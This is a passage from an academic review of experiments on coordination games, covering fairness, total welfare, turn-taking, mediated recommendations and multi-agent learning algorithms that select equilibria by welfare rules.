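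Level-k reasoning can explain this reversal if level-0 players only lean towards their favourite, but not in its simplest version, where a level-1 player insists however small the difference in payoffs is. Suppose level-0 players choose their favourite 60% of the time. A level-1 player then coordinates with probability 0.6 by giving way and 0.4 by insisting, so giving way is better unless the favourite pays at least 1.5 times as much. The level-1 player therefore gives way at £11 against £10 and insists at £17 against £4.

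Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues used the same kind of bargaining task to test whether hiding the conflict would help people coordinate. Players who knew only their own payoffs could not tell whether there was a conflict, but they coordinated no better than players in a Battle of the Sexes who knew there was one. When players knew no exact payoffs, labels helped more, though still less than when players knew there was no conflict. People seem to find it hard to ignore their own payoffs, even when these don't help them predict what the other player will do.

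### An equal outcome as a focal point

In the Battle of the Sexes games that these experiments used, the two equilibria are mirror images, so neither is fairer than the other. Adding a third option can change this. Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017), in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, gave each participant eighteen games with three options, shown as three circles of the same colour, with payoffs in euros. The players earned nothing unless they chose the same circle. Two of the games differ by a single euro:

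| Options | Chose the third option |
|---|---|
| (10,9), (9,10), (9,9) | 69% |
| (10,9), (9,10), (9,8) | 5.6% |

In both games, the third option is the best plan for two people who cannot communicate. The other two are mirror images, so players who picked between them at random would match half the time and average 4.75 each. If both choose the third option, each gets at least 8. Team reasoning leads players to this option, because it means asking which combination of choices would be best for both players and then doing one's part. Level-k reasoning never leads to it, except by chance at level 0, because a level-1 player chooses the option that offers them 10 and a level-2 player chooses the option that offers a level-1 partner 10. The 69% therefore fits team reasoning and the 5.6% fits level-k reasoning. Faillo and colleagues conclude that no single theory is likely to explain behaviour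 in these games, and that equal payoffs encourage people to think as a team.

Inequity aversion alone does not explain the 69%. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, the row player values (10,9) at 10 − *β* and (9,9) at 9. The row player would prefer the equal option only if *β* were above 1, which means being willing to give up more than a euro to remove a one-euro lead over someone else. The model normally excludes this. Players seem to have chosen the equal option because it was easy to notice and each could expect the other to notice it too.

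Crawford and colleagues had earlier run similar games in which the options were slices of a pie and one slice had its own colour. Faillo and colleagues report the results:

| Options, with the differently coloured one last | Chose the coloured option |
|---|---|
| (6,5), (5,6), (5,5) | 90% |
| (10,5), (5,10), (5,5) | 83% |
| (6,5), (5,6), (7,5) | 29% |
| (6,7), (7,6), (7,5) | 7% |

In the second game, most people chose an outcome with a total of 10 over outcomes with a total of 15. A utilitarian could accept this choice, because players who cannot tell the two larger outcomes apart will choose different ones half the time, which makes the expected total 7.5. In the third game, few people chose the coloured option, even though it had its own colour and the largest total of the three, by 12 to 11. Equal payoffs made an option stand out much more than having the largest total did.

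Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues describe research into players' reasoning that found more level-k reasoning in Battle of the Sexes and more team reasoning in games without conflict. This fits the idea that conflict changes how people approach the problem, as well as what they want from it.

### Equality against its rivals

López-Pérez, Pintér and Kiss tested their equity principle, which selects the equilibrium with the smallest payoff gap, against six other rules. In their experiment, 126 students in Madrid each played six games with two options, without feedback, and were paid for one game chosen at random. None of the games was an ordinary Battle of the Sexes, for which the principle makes no prediction. Random guessing would be right half the time.

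| Rule | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Equity principle | 65% |
| Risk dominance | 58% |
| Level 1 | 54% |
| Go for your own highest payoff | 53% |
| Largest total | 52% |
| Level 2 | 50% |
| Choose the option with the best worst case | 46% |

Different people followed different rules. López-Pérez and colleagues tested pairs of rules by assigning each participant to whichever rule in the pair better fitted their choices. The pair that fitted best overall was the equity principle, with 60% of participants, and risk dominance, with 40%.

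In two of the six games, the utilitarian and the egalitarian recommend different equilibria. One has equilibria (120,120) and (90,160), with these payoffs:

| | Column: left | Column: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: top** | 120, 120 | 85, 85 |
| **Row: bottom** | 80, 80 | 90, 160 |

About 79% of the column players chose left, giving up the chance of 160. Level-1 reasoning favors right, which pays more on average against an opponent who chooses at random (122.5 compared with 100). Random pairs would reach the equal outcome 68% of the time and the unequal one 3% of the time. But the equal outcome is also risk-dominant, because a row player who deviates from (90,160) loses only 5, and its total payoff is only 10 below the unequal outcome's 250.

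The other game is a harder test. Its equilibria are (190,95) and (120,100), so the column player gains 5 from the more equal one and the row player loses 70. Risk dominance, level-1 reasoning and the total payoff all favour (190,95). But random pairs would reach (120,100) 35% of the time and (190,95) only 17% of the time, and would fail to coordinate the other 48%. Some of this may be caution instead of fairness, because the row player's option at the more equal equilibrium pays 120 whatever the column player does, while the alternative could pay as little as 80. Caution doesn't explain the choices of the column players, 60% of whom chose their option at that equilibrium even though it had the lower worst case. However, that equilibrium also pays them slightly more.

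Only 37% of choices followed the principle when the equilibria were (90,100) and (40,40), so that both players would do better at the unequal one. With (110,100) and (90,90), 60% did, but Isoni, Sugden and Zheng point out that the option leading to (90,90) was also safe, because it paid 90 for certain. In their own games, where players earned nothing unless their choices matched, most people chose the efficient outcome even if it was unequal.

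### A much larger total

In the games from Madrid, equality was fairly cheap. Aoyagi, Nishimura and Okano (2021), in *Voluntary redistribution mechanism in asymmetric coordination games*, made it expensive. They recruited 124 students at Osaka University for what they call inequality games. This is one of them:

| | Column: X | Column: Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: X** | 320, 80 | 60, 20 |
| **Row: Y** | 260, 60 | 100, 100 |

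The two players' payoffs total 400 when both choose X and 200 when both choose Y, but the column player gets 80 at X and 100 at Y. In two other versions, the row player's payoff at X is 160 in one and 480 in the other, and the column player's payoffs stay the same.

Before playing, some of the participants chose an outcome for both players by themselves. When column players did this, 81% of their choices were the equal outcome. In the game itself, however, column players chose X 73% of the time. Most of them apparently conceded because they expected the row player to go for X, or because X was safer, not because they thought it was the better outcome. The row players chose X 68% of the time. Putting these results beside those from Madrid:

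| Equilibrium with the larger total | Equilibrium better for the worse-off player | Met at the larger total | Met at the other | Missed each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (90,160) | (120,120) | 3% | 68% | 29% |
| (190,95) | (120,100) | 17% | 35% | 48% |
| (160,80), (320,80) or (480,80) | (100,100) | 48% | 8% | 45% |

(The last row combines the three Osaka games, and its figures are rounded.) Neither total welfare nor equality prevailed in every game. When they favored different equilibria and the difference in total welfare was large, nearly half the pairs reached neither equilibrium.

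The Osaka games are also a good test of why people choose as they do, because only the row player's payoffs vary. An inequity-averse column player prefers Y whatever the row player does if their *α* is above 1.5 in the version with 160, 0.3 in the version with 320, and 1/6 in the version with 480. If column players are inequity-averse, the share choosing Y should therefore rise steeply with the row player's payoff, whereas it should fall if they care about the total, because X becomes more valuable. Greater inequality had little or no overall effect on choices in these games.

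We would expect a stable average if people considered only their own payoffs, because the column player's payoffs are the same in all three versions, and so is the amount the row player gains or loses by switching. Level-1 reasoning and risk dominance also both select X in every version. But some participants moved towards Y as inequality rose and others moved towards X, and the two groups roughly cancelled out. So there may be similar numbers of inequity-averse people and people who care about total welfare.

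Participants faced new partners each round and saw the results as they went along, so they had some chance to learn. Aoyagi and colleagues also showed them the formula behind the payoffs, and found that people chose X more often when they saw the formula. The 48% may therefore be higher than it would be among people who saw only the table.

### Voluntary transfers

A selfish row player has no reason to compensate the column player once the game is over. Aoyagi and colleagues tested whether people do so anyway. In the last part of the experiment, each player could give any part of their earnings to the other after seeing the result.

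When both players had chosen X, the row player sent the column player something in 52% of cases. The average transfer was about 11, 28 and 42 points in the three versions, in order of increasing inequality. After subtracting the little they sent back, column players ended up with roughly 90, 107 and 120 points at X. The equal outcome would have given them 100, so in the two more unequal versions even column players who cared only about themselves did better on average by conceding.

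The prospect of a transfer raised the share of games in which pairs coordinated on X from 48% to 70%, and cut the share in which they failed to coordinate from 45% to 27%. The average total payoff rose by about 13%. Column players ended up with more, but row players' final payoffs did not rise significantly, apparently because row players handed over most of what they gained from better coordination.

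Gratitude seems to matter more here than a general wish to make payoffs more equal. In a second set of games, the column player got 110 at X and 100 at Y, so choosing X was in both players' interest. For the same ratio of payoffs, row players were further ahead at X than in the first set, but only a third of them sent anything. Aoyagi and colleagues infer that row players reward a sacrifice, and don't see choosing X as one when the column player would have done so anyway.

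Every session ran the games without transfers first, so practice may account for part of the improvement in the games with transfers. The smaller change in the games without conflict, from 81% to 90% meeting at X, suggests that practice does not account for all of the improvement, although those games also had less room to improve. Row players kept most of the surplus even with transfers, so an egalitarian would still have preferred a binding agreement.

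### A larger total without a conflict

A French experiment found that groups coordinated more often when the payoffs were less equal. Gueye, Quérou and Soubeyran (2020), in *Social Preferences and Coordination*, put 270 people in Montpellier into groups of three, with roles A, B and C. Each member decided whether to join a project. The best outcome for the group was for all three to join, and this was also an equilibrium:

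| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High inequality: all join | 111 | 87 | 60 | 258 |
| High inequality: only A and B join | 90 | 60 | 60 | 210 |
| Low inequality: all join | 62 | 61 | 60 | 183 |
| Low inequality: only A and B join | 61 | 60 | 60 | 181 |

The key member is C, who gets 60 by staying out and at most 60 by joining. A C who joins loses 28 if only B stays out, 22 if only A does, and 50 if both do. These figures are the same in both games. An inequity-averse C should join less often under high inequality, because joining puts the others further ahead. A C who cares about the total should join more often, because joining adds 48 to the others' payoffs under high inequality and only 2 under low inequality.

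In the first ten rounds, groups achieved full participation 28.5% of the time under high inequality and 11.4% under low inequality. The difference was already about 17 percentage points in the first round, before anyone had seen a result. C joined 37% of the time under high inequality and 19% under low inequality. Gueye and colleagues attribute this to concern for total welfare.

That is probably right about the direction, but C's risk changed too. B joined 53% of the time under high inequality, compared with 31% under low inequality, because B now had something to gain. If C's choices were independent of the others', joining would have lowered C's payoff by about 16 points on average under high inequality and about 24 under low inequality. A C with a small, constant wish to help the group might join more often under high inequality because C would lose fewer points by helping. The researchers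 predicted that risk alone would leave C's behaviour unchanged, but this assumes that C expects the others to join equally often in both games. They also measured each person's altruism and inequity aversion in separate games about dividing money, and these measures did not help predict who joined.

Inequality rose with the total in this experiment, so the result does not show that inequality itself helps. No one had to accept a worse equilibrium for the sake of the others, so the experiment is weak evidence about the asymmetric Battle of the Sexes, where the column player loses 1 by going to B. It does show that an unequal distribution does not always deter people from choosing a larger total.

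### Chicken with one stronger side

All these experiments are closer to Battle of the Sexes than to Chicken. *Beyond Hawks and Doves* (Bigoni, Blazquez De Paz and Le Coq, 2024) studied Chicken, which biologists call Hawk-Dove, with 432 participants in Bologna. Each person chose a number from 0, the most aggressive option, to 10, the most accommodating. Groups of four "red" and four "blue" players met in random pairs for 15 rounds before new groups formed, for five sets of 15 rounds in all.

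In the symmetric version, whoever gives way gets 24 and the other gets 76. In the asymmetric version, the red players are stronger. If red gives way, red gets 35 and blue gets 65. If blue gives way, red gets 87 and blue gets 13. The payoffs in every equilibrium add up to 100, so a utilitarian is indifferent between them, while an egalitarian wants the stronger side to give way.

By the end, the estimated rate of equilibrium play was 46% in the asymmetric version and 24% in the symmetric one. The stronger players were the more accommodating side in 97% of groups. Payoffs were slightly less unequal overall in the asymmetric version than in the symmetric one, because the stronger players' advantage had led to the equilibrium that favoured the weaker players.

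Asymmetry helped here, while a 2% difference in payoffs sharply reduced coordination in Chicago, because the two experiments made different comparisons. Crawford and colleagues began with players who did not care where they met, then gave them conflicting preferences while leaving the equilibria as mirror images. In Bologna the players already disagreed in the symmetric version, so making one side stronger added no new conflict. It did make the two kinds of equilibrium different, which gave the players a way to tell which one to expect. Asymmetry harms coordination when it creates a conflict that the payoffs do not settle, and it can help when it singles out one equilibrium. The asymmetric Battle of the Sexes singles out two, B for its total payoff and S for its equality, which is why results for games of that kind vary so much.

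Fairness may not be what singled out the equilibrium in Bologna. We can see this by looking only at the two extreme options, with payoffs calculated from the experiment's formula:

| | Blue accommodates | Blue fights |
|---|---|---|
| **Red accommodates** | 57, 43 | 35, 65 |
| **Red fights** | 87, 13 | 6, 4 |

Blue loses only 9 by fighting back when red fights, whereas red loses 29 by fighting back when blue fights. Risk dominance therefore favours the same equilibrium as equality, by 638 to 270. A level-1 blue player would also fight, while a level-1 red player would be almost indifferent, averaging 46.5 from fighting and 46 from accommodating. Bigoni and colleagues acknowledge that both risk and a dislike of inequality could explain their result. Red gives way in four of the equilibria and blue in only two, which may also have made the fairer result easier to notice.

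The benefit took time to appear. In the first round of the asymmetric version, only 14% of blue players, the weaker side, accommodated fully, compared with 26% in the symmetric version, so they were insisting from the start. But only 29% of the stronger players accommodated fully, and the estimated rate of equilibrium play was at first lower than in the symmetric version. The stronger players learned to give way only after meeting opponents who refused to.

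## Experiments with repeated play and recommendations

Partners who play repeatedly can share the good outcomes between them, which strangers who play once cannot do. In a symmetric Battle of the Sexes, taking turns gives both players the same average payoff without lowering the total. In an asymmetric game, the players must also decide how many turns each should get, and utilitarians and egalitarians still disagree about that.

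### Three ways to share the turns

Romero and Zhang (2018), in *Normative conflict and history dependence in repeated coordination games*, had 144 students at the University of Arizona play this version of Battle of the Sexes:

| | Column insists | Column gives way |
|---|---|---|
| **Row insists** | −1, −1 | 10*θ*, 0 |
| **Row gives way** | 0, 10 | −1, −1 |

The game is symmetric when *θ* is 1. As *θ* rises to 5, the row player gains more from insisting, while the column player's payoffs stay the same. In a single round, the two equilibria are equal by the egalitarian standard, because the worse-off player gets 0 at both. Over many rounds, the egalitarian outcome is for the column player to insist *θ* times for every time the row player does, so that both earn the same.

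The utilitarian wants the row player to insist in every round. Strict alternation, in which each player gets every second turn, lies between the two:

| Pattern | Average payoffs at *θ* = 2 | Average payoffs at *θ* = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Row always insists | 20, 0 | 50, 0 |
| Strict alternation | 10, 5 | 25, 5 |
| Equal payoffs | 6.67, 6.67 | 8.33, 8.33 |

Strict alternation is also close to the split of turns that maximizes the Nash product. If the disagreement point is the outcome where both players insist, that split gives the row player 52.5% of the turns at *θ* = 2 and 54% at *θ* = 5.

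Equal payoffs are harder to organise than the other two patterns. Game theorists often measure a strategy's complexity by the number of states in the simplest machine that can play it. Always insisting takes one state, and alternating takes two because the player has to remember whose turn it is. Equal payoffs require a player to keep track of their place in a cycle of *θ* + 1 rounds, which takes six states when *θ* = 5. Earlier research had found that people prefer simple strategies, so Romero and Zhang had reason to expect equal payoffs to be rare.

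However, the screen showed both players' running totals, so as a shortcut a player could insist when behind and give way when ahead. Of the 52 matches that ended in a regular equal-payoff cycle, 41 fit this rule. In the other 11, the players must have kept track in some other way.

### What the pairs settled on

Each student played five long matches, each with a different partner. After every round there was a 99% chance of another, and matches lasted between 67 and 142 rounds. In half of the groups, *θ* rose from 1 to 5 over the five matches. In the other half it fell from 5 to 1. The table shows how the 288 asymmetric matches ended:

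| Final pattern | *θ* rising | *θ* falling | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict alternation | 34% | 12% | 23% |
| Equal payoffs | 14% | 22% | 18% |
| Row always insists | 3% | 6% | 5% |
| Column always insists | 4% | 6% | 5% |
| None of these | 44% | 53% | 49% |

About half of the pairs never settled on any of these patterns. When they failed to coordinate, it was nearly always because both players insisted. At *θ* = 5, a pair's combined payoff averaged about 17 per round in the players' last match and about 13 in their first, out of a possible 50.

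The outcome with the largest total was no more common than its opposite, in which the column player always insists, which gives the lowest total possible without a clash. Romero and Zhang take this as a sign that stubbornness, rather than concern for the total, produced both outcomes. Every column player who ended up always conceding had at some point been the row player in a match where the column player always insisted or where both players did. Someone who cared about the total would have tried to avoid both of those results.

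The total may still have mattered to people. The utilitarian pattern left the column player with nothing, round after round, which is much harder to accept than getting 1 instead of 2 in the asymmetric Battle of the Sexes. Strict alternation also has a considerably larger total than equal payoffs, 30 against 16.7 at *θ* = 5. One participant who kept proposing alternation said afterwards that it seemed "the best way to maximize profits overall".

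That participant was the row player in a match at *θ* = 2, and the column player wanted equal payoffs. Neither gave in, and both averaged 4.5 per round. Each would have done better by accepting the other's rule. Under the column player's rule, both would have earned about 6.7, and under the row player's rule, the row player would have earned 10 and the column player 5. According to Romero and Zhang, row players generally leaned towards alternation and column players towards equal payoffs, so people tended to favour the principle that paid them more.

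They may still have been sincere. In Fehr and Schmidt's model of inequity aversion, a column player prefers an endless clash to strict alternation if *α*, the weight on being behind, is above 6/(5(*θ* − 1)). This threshold is 1.2 at *θ* = 2 and 0.3 at *θ* = 5. The median *α* in one earlier experiment was 0.61, so at *θ* = 5 a typical column player would rather lose 1 in every round than earn 5 while the row player earns 25. A row player prefers equal payoffs to alternation only if *β*, the weight on being ahead, is at least *θ*/(*θ* + 1). This threshold is never less than 2/3 in the asymmetric games, and the median *β* in the same experiment was 0.53. Two people with ordinary preferences could therefore fail to find a rule both would accept.

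### The influence of the first game

Groups that began with the symmetric game ended up alternating much more often than groups that began with *θ* = 5. In the symmetric game, alternation gives the players both equal turns and equal payoffs. Once *θ* rises, they have to choose between equal turns and equal payoffs, and the simplest course is to keep alternating. Players who start at *θ* = 5 face the inequality immediately.

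The third match gives the fairest comparison, because *θ* was 3 in both orders and everyone had already played two matches. Strict alternation emerged in 33% of pairs when *θ* was rising and 19% when it was falling, while equal payoffs emerged in 14% and 25%. With only twelve groups in each order, either difference alone could be due to chance, but in a statistical model of all the asymmetric matches, the odds of ending at equal payoffs rather than alternation were about 4.5 times as high when *θ* was falling.

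Pairs were also more likely to reach equal payoffs if the players had done so with earlier partners. The chance was 19 percentage points higher if one player had, and 86 points higher if both had. For alternation, the increases were 15 and 48 points. Part of this is probably due to the players' preferences, since a person who cares about equal payoffs will look for them with every partner. The comparison between the two orders is better evidence that earlier play affects later play, because the researchers set the order.

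The players carried over a principle and not just a sequence of moves, because the six-round cycle needed to equalise payoffs at *θ* = 5 no longer works at *θ* = 4. One participant instead let one player build up a lead of about 100 and then let the other catch up, which produced a 17-round cycle with one partner.

### Taking turns in symmetric games

In a symmetric game, strict alternation satisfies both standards, so the remaining question is whether people manage it when each single round is very unequal. In *Compromise or Alternation?* (2026), 96 students at Tsinghua University played three matches of 20 rounds, each with a fixed partner. The game had two unequal equilibria with a total of 300 and a third equilibrium, C, that paid each player 100. The researchers varied how unequal the first two were:

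| Payoffs at the unequal equilibria | Both chose C | Met at an unequal equilibrium | Missed each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 and 50 | 11.6% | 75.8% | 12.6% |
| 220 and 80 | 9.6% | 81.3% | 9.1% |
| 180 and 120 | 1.9% | 87.6% | 10.6% |

In a single round, an egalitarian would choose C in the first two versions, where the worse-off player would otherwise get 50 or 80. In the third version, C is worse for both players, and only the equity principle, which favors the smallest gap between payoffs, would select it. Participants hardly ever chose it there. Most pairs did better than C. The most common strategy in all three versions was alternation, which gives each player 150 on average.

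The differences in the last column are too small to mean much. The statistical tests treat every round as independent evidence, although the 20 rounds each pair plays are closely related.

An equal option can hinder a better arrangement. In an earlier experiment with the most unequal version, He and Wu (2020) found that the equal option, C, helped strangers coordinate in single encounters, but fixed partners took longer to begin alternating and earned less in total when it was available.

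Players in shorter relationships have less time to establish turn-taking. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2022) had 330 people in Heidelberg and Frankfurt play a symmetric Battle of the Sexes in which a match had only a 75% chance of continuing after each round. In each equilibrium, one player earned 48 and the other earned 25 in one version of the game and 12 in the other. The odds of coordinating were 38% lower in the more unequal version.

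Self-interest could explain that drop without any dislike of inequality, because giving way paid 12 instead of 25. In the randomised equilibrium of a single round, players insist 66% of the time in the first version and 80% in the second, so they coordinate in 45% and 32% of rounds, respectively. That would lower the odds of coordinating by 43%, close to the observed drop.

The experiment mainly tested what happens when players know how their partner did on a reasoning test. In the less unequal version, this knowledge made the higher scorers insist more often, and the odds of coordinating fell by about a fifth. Alaoui, Janezic and Penta's model implies the opposite for some single encounters, where a perceived difference in ability should help players coordinate. In the more unequal version, the higher scorers did not insist more often, and the lower scorers got their favourite outcome more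 often than without the information.

In Lambrecht and colleagues' regression, the odds of coordinating were about 32% lower with high inequality and disclosure than with low inequality and no disclosure. Lambrecht and colleagues write that the odds were 38% higher, but that figure is only the interaction term, which has to be multiplied by the separate effects of inequality and disclosure.

### Recommendations that are fair only in advance

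Strangers who meet only once cannot take turns, but a computer can toss a coin and tell each of them what to do. Anbarcı, Feltovich and Gürdal (2018), in *Payoff inequity reduces the effectiveness of correlated–equilibrium recommendations*, compare this to a traffic light at a crossroads. The light is equally likely to favour either driver, and both gain by obeying it. If the crossroads is next to a foul-smelling chemical plant, whoever gets the red light has to wait in the stench. Each driver is still equally likely to get the green light, but the outcomes are less equal, and a driver may be tempted to ignore a red light.

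In their experiment, a coin toss decides which player is advised to insist and which to give way. If both follow their recommendations, the player advised to insist earns *M* and the other earns a smaller amount, *n*. If both insist or both give way, neither earns anything.

Suppose that the unfavoured player expects the other to insist. Obeying pays *n* but leaves the player *M* − *n* behind, which in Fehr and Schmidt's model is worth *n* − *α*(*M* − *n*). Disobeying leaves both with 0. The unfavoured player therefore disobeys if

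*α* > *n*/(*M* − *n*).

Disobedience requires an *α* above 2.33, which is rare, when the payoffs are 10 and 7, but only above 0.11 when they are 10 and 1. It should therefore become more common as the payoff gap grows and as the sacrifice *n* shrinks.

Anbarcı and colleagues chose six pairs of payoffs to separate these two effects. In one sequence, from (7,1) to (10,1) to (13,1), only the gap grows. In another, from (13,7) to (10,4) to (7,1), the gap stays at 6 while the sacrifice shrinks. In a third, from (10,7) to (10,4) to (10,1), both change. Unfavoured players followed their recommendations less often as each sequence progressed, as the model predicts. Favoured players nearly always followed theirs.

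Neither of the two main standards supports this disobedience, which lowers the total from *M* + *n* to 0 and the worse-off player's payoff from *n* to 0. Only someone who dislikes the payoff gap itself has a reason to disobey, and they also have to disregard that the coin gave both players the same chance. Diamond thought that a fair chance could justify an unequal result, but some people apparently find this justification weaker once they have lost the toss.

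### Envy or doubt?

A selfish player may also disobey a recommendation if they doubt that the other player will follow theirs. In experiments with Chicken, Cason and Sharma (2007) found that people followed recommendations more readily when they played against computers that always did so. In one treatment the computer's earnings went to another participant, so players could still envy someone. Cason and Sharma concluded that people disobeyed because they doubted that the other player would follow the recommendation.

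Doubt could explain much of the result in Battle of the Sexes too. Suppose that the unfavoured player thinks the favoured player will disobey, and so give way, with probability *d*. Obeying then pays *n*(1 − *d*) on average and insisting pays *Md*, so a selfish player disobeys if

*d* > *n*/(*M* + *n*).

The two conditions rank the six games in exactly the same order:

| *M*, *n* | Average payoff if both obey | Average payoff in the randomised equilibrium | Disobeys out of envy if *α* is above | Disobeys out of doubt if *d* is above |
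|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13, 1 | 7 | 0.93 | 0.08 | 7% |
| 10, 1 | 5.5 | 0.91 | 0.11 | 9% |
| 7, 1 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.17 | 12.5% |
| 10, 4 | 7 | 2.86 | 0.67 | 29% |
| 13, 7 | 10 | 4.55 | 1.17 | 35% |
| 10, 7 | 8.5 | 4.12 | 2.33 | 41% |

Both thresholds depend only on the ratio of *n* to *M* and rise with it, so the explanations give the same ranking for any choice of payoffs in games of this form. Doubt also explains why favoured players obey. With payoffs of 10 and 1, a selfish favoured player would insist unless they thought the other player was more than 91% likely to insist too.

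Anbarcı and colleagues' model assumes that each player expects the other to follow a recommendation to insist, so it cannot be used to detect doubt about this. The best evidence for their interpretation is that favoured players did follow the recommendation nearly every time. An unfavoured player who expected otherwise was mistaken, and with payoffs of 10 and 1 would have had to expect disobedience more than 9% of the time for insisting to be the better choice.

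The Osaka experiment by Aoyagi and colleagues suggests the opposite, because column players' choices there hardly changed on average when only the row player's payoff rose. In the six games with recommendations, raising *M* increases both the payoff gap and what the unfavoured player could win by insisting successfully. If people respond mainly to their own possible payoffs, greater inequality should matter in the games with recommendations but not in Osaka, which is what happened. Envy can explain both results only if participants who cared about the total payoff offset its effect in Osaka.

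The difference between Chicken and Battle of the Sexes may also matter. In Battle of the Sexes, each player can work out the other's recommendation from their own, but private recommendations in Chicken don't always allow this. In the earlier example with Duffy and Feltovich's payoffs, a player told to swerve no longer gains by obeying if more than one in five of the players told to go straight swerve instead. Players therefore have more to be unsure about in Chicken, and the unfavoured player's result is less certain to be unequal. Doubt could plausibly dominate there, with envy playing a larger part in Battle of the Sexes. Having people play the six games against computers whose earnings go to another person would test this directly.

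For the asymmetric Battle of the Sexes, the answer affects which equilibrium a mediator can get people to play. Suppose the computer recommends either B, with payoffs of (4,1), or S, with payoffs of (2,2). A selfish column player follows a recommendation to play B unless they think the probability that the row player will disobey is more than one third. The same threshold applies to a selfish row player when the recommendation is S, so the two recommendations are equally secure if doubt about the other player is the only obstacle. Envy weakens only the recommendation to play B. Among envious players, the egalitarian equilibrium (S) is therefore easier to recommend successfully than the utilitarian one (B), even if they have no view about which is right.

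### Which advice people follow, and whether they want it

How well recommendations work also depends on their content. Duffy and Feltovich found that recommendations in Chicken worked better when they formed a correlated equilibrium that was better for both players than the randomised equilibrium. People have little reason to trust that others will follow a scheme that often recommends crashing. Bone and colleagues (2013) found that recommendations were less effective when they left out a cooperative outcome with the largest total payoff. Mutual swerving is often such an outcome, so if a mediator recommends only the two one-sided equilibria, both utilitarians and egalitarians may be drawn to mutual swerving instead.

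An egalitarian mediator would often need a loaded coin, as in the asymmetric Chicken game. Kurz and colleagues (2017) varied each player's chance of being the favoured one and, as Anbarcı and colleagues report, found that this had little effect on whether people followed the recommendations. Unequal chances may therefore be easier to accept than unequal results. Schelling had similarly suggested that the white line down the middle of a road could be well off centre before the disadvantaged side gained by ignoring it.

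In another part of their experiment, Anbarcı and colleagues let one player in each pair, picked at random, decide whether both would receive recommendations. Their model predicts that people should want recommendations less often in the more unequal games, where they are less likely to work. Players also have a selfish reason to decline them, because turning down a fair coin toss may signal that they intend to insist on the outcome they prefer. However, demand for recommendations did not differ systematically between the games, even though unfavoured players were more likely to disobey them in some games than in others.

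## Learning algorithms that build in a selection rule

A programmer can build a rule for choosing between equilibria into the agents, whereas people may ignore a mediator's recommendation. Researchers have done this with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually chooses the actions that bring the highest rewards more often. The rewards take the place of payoffs, so the programmer can set them to favour the largest total, the best result for the worse-off agent, or something else.

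### Correlated Q-learning

Amy Greenwald and Keith Hall introduced correlated Q-learning in 2003. It builds on Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a table of the long-run reward it expects from each action in each situation. In a game, the reward also depends on what the other agent does, so the table needs an entry for every combination of both agents' actions.

Suppose the agents take the combination of actions *a* in situation *s* and end up in situation *s*′. Agent *i* then updates its estimate:

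*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − *μ*)*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) + *μ*[*r*ᵢ + *δV*ᵢ(*s*′)]

Here *r*ᵢ is the reward the agent has just received, *δ* is the discount factor, and *μ* determines how much one new experience changes the estimate. To find *V*ᵢ(*s*′), the value of the new situation, the algorithm treats the estimates for *s*′ as a payoff matrix, selects a correlated equilibrium of that matrix, and calculates agent *i*'s expected payoff in that equilibrium.

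A matrix can have many correlated equilibria, so the algorithm needs a rule for picking one. Greenwald and Hall tried four. The utilitarian version maximises the sum of the agents' expected payoffs, the egalitarian version maximises the smallest, and the "republican" version maximises the largest. In the "libertarian" version, each agent works out which equilibrium is best for itself and plays its own part in it. In a single round of the two asymmetric games, the four versions lead to these payoffs:

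| Version | Battle of the Sexes, *x* = 4 | Chicken, *t* = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 4, 1 | 8, 1 |
| Egalitarian | 2, 2 | 3.85, 3.85 |
| Republican | 4, 1 | 8, 1 |
| Libertarian | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The egalitarian payoffs in Chicken come from the private recommendations calculated earlier, in which both players swerve 3 times in 13. Each libertarian agent chooses its own favourite equilibrium, so the two miss each other in Battle of the Sexes and crash in Chicken. The first three versions avoid this, but only if both agents use the same version and can see each other's rewards.

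Greenwald, Hall and Zinkevich (2005), in *Correlated Q-Learning*, found that the method learned correlated equilibria in a standard set of test games. They proved that certain versions converge in zero-sum games and in games where the agents have identical interests. Welfare standards don't conflict in either class when there are two agents, because each agent's payoff is the same in every equilibrium of a zero-sum game, and agents with identical interests agree on which equilibrium is best.

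Munoz de Cote and Littman (2012), in *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games*, applied the first three versions to a Chicken game on a grid. They calculated the values directly instead of learning them by trial and error. In the game, two agents race to a goal worth 100, and each step costs 1. Both prefer the central path, but only one can enter it at a time. The side path has a barrier, and each attempt to pass it has a 50% chance of success.

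All three versions gave the same result. One agent took the central path and earned 88.3, while the other took the side path and earned 43.7. This makes sense for the utilitarian and republican versions, because the mirror-image equilibrium has the same total and the same highest payoff. It is odd for the egalitarian version, because a coin toss between the two equilibria is also a correlated equilibrium and would give each agent 66 on average. Munoz de Cote and Littman do not explain why the egalitarian version failed to find this equilibrium.

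*Phi-Actor-Critic* (Lee, Lelli and colleagues, 2026) later extended the utilitarian version to neural networks. Its algorithm maximises total reward while limiting each agent's regret, meaning how much the agent could have gained by switching actions. Lee and colleagues argue that this limit also promotes fairness, because an agent that always yields would have high regret. But in the one-sided equilibria of Chicken, the driver who swerves would gain nothing by switching and so has no regret. The regret limit therefore does not explain why they found more balanced play in Chicken than other algorithms achieved.

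They also tested the algorithm in Harvest, a game where agents share apples that regrow only if the agents leave enough unpicked. Agents using the algorithm collected a total reward of 134, compared with 117 for a standard method, but their rewards were less equal, with a Gini coefficient (where 0 means perfect equality) of 0.26 instead of 0.18.

Some algorithms make the welfare standard easy to replace. *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning Over Dynamic Networks* (2026) applies the same learning process twice to a seven-agent game with three equilibria, once to look for the equilibrium with the largest sum of payoffs and once to look for the one with the largest sum of log payoffs, which also has the largest product of payoffs. In *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games* (2025), which equilibrium is selected depends on how strongly an agent's payoff affects its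 willingness to explore, as in Pradelski and Young's rule.

### Enforcing an equal outcome

Munoz de Cote and Littman's own algorithm, FolkEgal, is for two agents who repeat the same game indefinitely. It relies on the folk theorem, a result about repeated games. Agents who care about their average payoff can sustain any feasible pair of averages, as long as each gets more than it could guarantee itself against a hostile opponent. Each can threaten to hold the other down to that guaranteed payoff. Many pairs of averages meet this condition, and FolkEgal looks for the most egalitarian one:

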